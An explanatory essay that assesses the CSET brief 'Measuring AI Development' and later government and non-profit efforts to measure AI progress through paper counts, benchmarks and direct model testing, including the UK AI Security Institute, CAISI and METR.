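Even a test on which scores can still rise a lot supports only some conclusions. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what the claim is, what the test measured, and whether the evidence connects the two. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer 65 percent correctly. They accept a high score as good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They want more evidence for claims about other sciences, and they think the score gives little support to claims about general reasoning.

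An EER of 0.52 percent on the basic VoxCeleb test is good evidence that a system can tell 40 celebrities apart in YouTube clips. Clark and colleagues claim much more when they write that continued progress could supplement intelligence work "in profound ways". They may be right, but intercepted phone calls differ from celebrity interviews in sound quality, language and whether the speaker wants to be recognised. Huh and colleagues list very noisy recordings and overlapping voices among the problems that VoxCeleb does not cover. They also warn that even the best systems are highly vulnerable to fake voices, a weakness that matters a great deal to a bank but that the EER does not measure.

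### Why image synthesis did not fit one cluster

The simple version of the method failed at an earlier stage for image synthesis, the generation of realistic pictures. The best cluster that Clark and colleagues could find, #1220, contained only seven of their 12 seed papers. It also contained many papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the dominant technique, in which one neural network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Some of the GAN papers were unrelated to image synthesis, and the cluster included work on generative grammar, a theory in linguistics.

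Clark and colleagues considered analysing the whole cluster anyway, but they could not separate the topics within it and left image synthesis out of the paper counts. They did not track a benchmark for it either. The brief shows a row of sample images from 2014 to 2019 instead of a score.

The choice of seeds may have made the result look worse than it was. Three of the 12 are partly or wholly about detecting deepfakes, which "Measuring AI Development" treats as separate from image synthesis and places in other clusters. If these three were among the five seeds outside #1220, then seven of the other nine were in it, or 78 percent, which is not far below the 86 percent for re-identification. The unrelated papers would still have been a problem.

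A more basic problem is that researchers mostly cite the work they build on. Someone who uses a GAN to generate faces and someone who uses one to produce extra training data for a medical system will both cite the original GAN papers, so the method tends to place their papers close together. A third researcher may generate equally realistic faces with another technique and cite different work, so the method places that paper elsewhere. Re-identification and speaker recognition probably avoided this problem because each has its own datasets and contests, which almost everyone in the field cites regardless of technique.

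Clark and colleagues propose combining several clusters in future work, which would catch more of the stray papers but also bring in more irrelevant ones. They had already rejected four further clusters because these were largely about other subjects, such as face recognition and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape). An analyst would then need to sort the papers by purpose, perhaps with software that classifies them by title and abstract, as Acharya and colleagues did for surveillance research. CSET's newer clusters may also help because they take account of wording as well as citations.

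Confusing a technique with its use became a more serious mistake after 2021, as image generation largely moved from GANs to diffusion models. These models start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly released Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, work this way. An analyst who used the GAN cluster to track image synthesis would have been watching the wrong technique while the pictures became much better.

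General-purpose models are even harder to track, because one model may write software, translate and answer medical questions. Papers on all these uses cite much the same technical work, so a citation cluster is unlikely to isolate the use a policymaker cares about. Benchmarking is harder too. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that developers rarely build or test such models with one task in mind, and that a valid test of an abstract skill such as reasoning is much harder to design than a test of a specific job. To learn whether these models are getting better at finding software flaws, for example, a government would probably do better to reverse the order of the method, starting with tests of that task and then looking for papers that report results on them.

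## Government capacity to measure AI: the argument and what has been built

Four months before the CSET brief, Whittlestone and Clark argued more broadly that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI. They listed security-relevant capabilities that officials could follow through public research and code, including re-identification, speaker recognition, and software that attacks or defends other software. "Measuring AI Development" then applied this approach to the first two.

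Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system performs a task or how fast companies are adopting it. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time and using the results in policy. For example, NIST made a measurement in 2019 when it tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Companies keep updating their products, so an agency would have to keep testing to know whether the differences had shrunk. An agency that monitored several fields could also compare them. If tools for attacking computers were improving much faster than tools for defending them, it could move research money toward defence.

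Whittlestone and Clark would let universities and companies do some of this work, but they want the government to set the objectives and keep the datasets, search tools and indexes. They expect the results to suit policy needs better when the people doing the measuring work closely with policymakers. Governments would also gain staff who understand the technology, and could reuse the infrastructure for new questions without depending on outsiders.

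Whittlestone and Clark's paper includes a good example of the risk of depending on outsiders, although they use it to make a different point. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest that tested how well robots could pick items from shelves and stow them. As they understand it, Amazon ended the contest because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A government that wanted to know how soon robots might replace warehouse workers would have found slow progress just as informative as fast progress.

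They also warn that the plan could fail if a government sets up a measurement body that has no connection to the right departments and produces information nobody can use in a decision. They recommend starting with small pilot projects, each answering a question that particular officials already have.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted "some version" of three developments if governments did not adopt the proposal. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful systems, and governments would lack the tools to respond. The knowledge gap between governments and companies would widen, and unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried, imprecise laws. Private interests would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial ends. These predictions are hard to judge because they have no deadline and governments have since adopted part of the proposal.

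### Clark's later appeals

Clark continued to argue that governments should measure AI. He made the case to a Senate committee in *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage* (Clark, 2022) and again in a book chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023).

His company, Anthropic, made a more specific request in April 2023. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* urged Congress to raise funding for NIST's AI programmes by $15 million over the 2023 level, including a $5 million increase that NIST had already requested. Anthropic argued that this funding had stagnated while AI advanced quickly, and that more money would let NIST standardise measurement techniques and build testbeds for general-purpose systems. It presented the increase as a "shovel ready" alternative to proposals for new agencies or a pause in AI development, though it also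 described measurement as a complement to other rules.

In *Import AI 446* (February 2026), Clark endorsed an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compares AI measurement with carbon dioxide monitoring and Covid tests, both of which made a problem visible enough for governments to plan around. Clark wants better accounting of computing power, cheaper ways to evaluate AI agents, and audit tools that protect companies' confidential information. The emphasis has shifted since 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to own the core infrastructure. The 2026 article calls for philanthropic and other alternative funding to build the necessary talent and institutions.

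Clark's position is awkward because he co-wrote a warning about privately funded measurement while working at an AI company, and he writes in the newsletter that he has built measurement teams at Anthropic, including its Frontier Red Team. An outsider can't easily tell whether such teams choose their questions for the public's benefit or the company's. The NIST proposal is more reassuring, because it would have strengthened a public agency that might publish results unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic could still benefit, since the proposal lists a market for certifying AI systems among its advantages. These possible conflicts of interest are a good reason to keep the work inside government, as Whittlestone and Clark originally recommended, but they don't make the argument for measurement wrong.

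### The data sources that disappeared

The CSET method depended on data that companies provided for free, and two of its sources have since closed. One was Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, authors, institutions and citations, which CSET used to find papers, count organisations and assign subjects. Microsoft announced in May 2021 that it would retire the service at the end of the year, so the brief appeared in the service's last month.

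The non-profit OurResearch launched a replacement, OpenAlex, almost immediately, in January 2022 (infoDOCKET, *Full Dump of the OpenAlex Dataset*, 2021). CSET adopted it, but the rest of its collection changed too. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) lists six sources for the later collection, and they do not include Dimensions or the Chinese database CNKI, both of which CSET used in 2021. If a new count showed a lower Chinese share than the brief did, the change of sources alone might explain it.

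The closure of Papers with Code was a bigger loss for the benchmark half of the method. Clark and colleagues had cited it as an example of the shared repository of test scores that they wanted the government to support, and Robert Stojnic, one of its creators, reviewed their brief. Meta owned the site. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, it closed in July 2025 and had 1,500 leaderboards covering more than 1,000 tasks.

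Coursera adds that the data are still public, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes some of the benchmark tables, leaderboards and links between papers and code as not fully recoverable. Both are probably true, if copies of much of the data survive but lack some of what the working site connected. Even a perfect copy would stop in 2025, so an analyst who wanted to find the current re-identification record, for instance, would have to search the papers by hand.

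Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it would continue the project. Papers with Code accepted results that researchers had reported anywhere, but Hugging Face requires the model to be public on its platform and to work with evaluation software the company supports. This makes results easier to check but leaves out closed models, including many of those a government would most want to follow.

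A Hugging Face engineer, nielz_r, has also started rebuilding Papers with Code. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, he says he uses AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards, and verifies the results himself. He had covered only prominent papers at the time, but software can now do a good part of the score collection that Clark and colleagues thought in 2021 required extensive expertise and manual work. A government could probably maintain its own repository for much less than it would have cost then.

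### CSET's later tools

CSET has since developed alternatives to the citation clusters that failed for image synthesis. Aiken and colleagues trained or instructed language models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts. For cybersecurity, they trained a model on arXiv's subject tags, as CSET had already done for AI. For chips and large language models (LLMs), they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary.

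They checked the results against papers that people had labelled. Precision is the share of the selected papers that really belong to the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's papers that the software finds. Multiplying the number of papers found by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the true total:

| Topic | Papers found since 2010 | Precision | Recall | Estimated true total |
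|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 542,000 |
| LLM development | 58,764 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 52,000 |
| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1,412,000 |

The last column is calculated from their figures and assumes that the labelled sample was representative. A fifth of the papers in the cybersecurity count do not belong there, but the classifier also misses a quarter of the papers that do, so the count is close to the estimated total. Such a count may be good enough to show growth but misleading about a particular country or laboratory if the classifier makes more mistakes with its papers. The classifiers also cover only papers in English.

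CSET released the classifications as open data and built them into free public tools, including the Map of Science. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private charity, paid for part of the work.

### Governments that test models directly

Other institutions study AI models directly. The largest government effort is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute is a directorate of the UK's science department and does research rather than regulation. It studies what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks.

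One of the institute's published trends compares the cyber capabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies run on their own computers. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but the two ranges overlap slightly, so the narrowing is modest. The lag suggests how long defenders have to prepare after a capable closed model is released, before attackers can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

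The institute also seems to have avoided the isolation that Whittlestone and Clark feared. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. The Prime Minister's Office published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's directors wrote in November. This access does not guarantee influence, but it means the institute's findings can reach decision-makers.

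Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments testing what an ordinary customer could buy, and they explicitly did not propose privileged access to companies' intellectual property. The UK's AI Security Institute works more closely with developers than that and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. An institute that relies on such agreements has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

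The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute. Its original task was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year, apparently for CAISI, along with the power to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. It also wants CAISI to help lead a consortium that would build technology for verifying how AI is used.

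The trend that Clark singles out in his newsletter comes from outside government. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks what it calls a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR found that the best models of the time, now long out of date, had a horizon of about an hour, and that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

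Unlike the scores that the CSET brief used, which cannot exceed 100 percent, time horizons have no upper limit. However, measuring longer horizons requires someone to keep designing longer tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them. METR's horizons and the UK institute's cyber comparison are much better than paper counts for judging what AI can do now. But METR's figures do not show which countries or universities are producing the underlying research, and a government would still want bibliometrics to find experts, follow international collaboration or decide which research to fund.

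### Objections

Paper counts miss the work that companies keep secret. In the CSET brief, companies made up only 6 percent of the organisations in the re-identification cluster and 11 percent in the speaker recognition cluster. Clark and colleagues could not tell how much of this reflected universities' greater willingness to publish. Researchers who do publish are also sharing their code less often. *Position* (2026) reports that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences it examined, and that the decline began in 2023 at two of them.

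Direct testing partly solves this problem, since an agency can test a model that no paper describes. Whittlestone and Clark add that security agencies could use classified data and confidential information from companies. But an agency that tests only products on sale will miss a stronger model that a company uses internally. To learn about that model, the government would need the company's cooperation or a law that requires disclosure.

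AI has also made papers much easier to write, so a field's paper count can rise even if its researchers are not making discoveries any faster.

Some of the extra papers may contain real advances, since AI has also become good at mathematics, but a paper count cannot distinguish these from weak papers. Clark and colleagues would presumably check the count against benchmark scores. That would help in re-identification, because more weak papers would not raise the best score, but it is not possible in a field without a common benchmark. An agency could instead count only accepted papers, but that number depends partly on how many papers a conference has room for. Growth rates that include 2025 and 2026 therefore need much more caution than the brief's figures for 2010 to 2020.

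Aiken, CSET's director of data science, raised a different problem in testimony to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body. She said that papers, citations, benchmarks, patents and investment "have come to define AI progress". CSET relies on these measures itself, and she considers them useful, but she argued that the US really cares about whether research leads to economic, social and security benefits. She proposed also tracking activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, surveys of AI adoption, incident reports, job postings and public attitudes.

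These would give a wider view, though some of her proposals have the same weakness as paper counts. For example, she suggests counting the audits and impact assessments in use, but an organisation can carry out many audits without making its systems any safer. She also suggests collecting qualitative evidence from the people affected, which seems more likely to capture what these counts don't measure.

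A more fundamental objection is that a government that insists on evidence first may act too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument about AI regulation in general. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) explains how a government could lose the option to act. A government might want to ban very large training runs, for example, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Eventually a dangerous model might need so little that nobody could enforce the ban. Once such a model existed, it would also be very hard to prove that every copy was gone. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to recognise the point of no return in advance, so they should act early.

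The UK institute's figures lend this worry some support. If the lag it found also held for a dangerous capability, a government that waited for a closed model to demonstrate the danger would have roughly half a year before an open equivalent appeared, and few legislatures work that fast. But this is an objection to waiting for measurements, and a government can take precautions while it measures. Barnett's own plan requires a great deal of measurement, since governments would have to track AI chips and monitor how data centres use them. Whittlestone and Clark also want measurement partly because it would let governments intervene earlier and with a lighter touch. Their argument is strongest if officials decide in advance what they will do when a measurement crosses a given threshold.

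### What became of the three recommendations

Clark and colleagues asked for continuous analysis, shared infrastructure and access for outsiders. Governments have made the most progress on continuous analysis, since the British and American institutes test new models as an ongoing task, though they do this by examining the models themselves rather than tracking research. The brief proposed that NIST add paper counts and benchmark scores to its face recognition tests, but NIST does not appear to have done so.

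CSET built most of the shared database itself, with some charitable funding, and made it available to agencies and the public. The benchmark repository is further from existing than it was, because the private site that came closest to it closed and no government body took it over.

CSET also did the most to open the data to outsiders. It launched the public Map of Science two months before the brief appeared, so the launch was not a response to the recommendation. Probasco and Schoeberl later tested expert review on research connected to the Defense Department, but that was a CSET experiment. The public "insight competitions" do not seem to have happened.

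The one documented link between the brief and a federal body is a footnote in Aiken's testimony to a federal advisory committee, which cites "Measuring AI Development" as one of six examples of CSET's work with standard measures. Clark was himself a member of that committee in September 2022, so it could learn of his ideas from him directly. There is no documented connection between the brief and the creation of either government institute.
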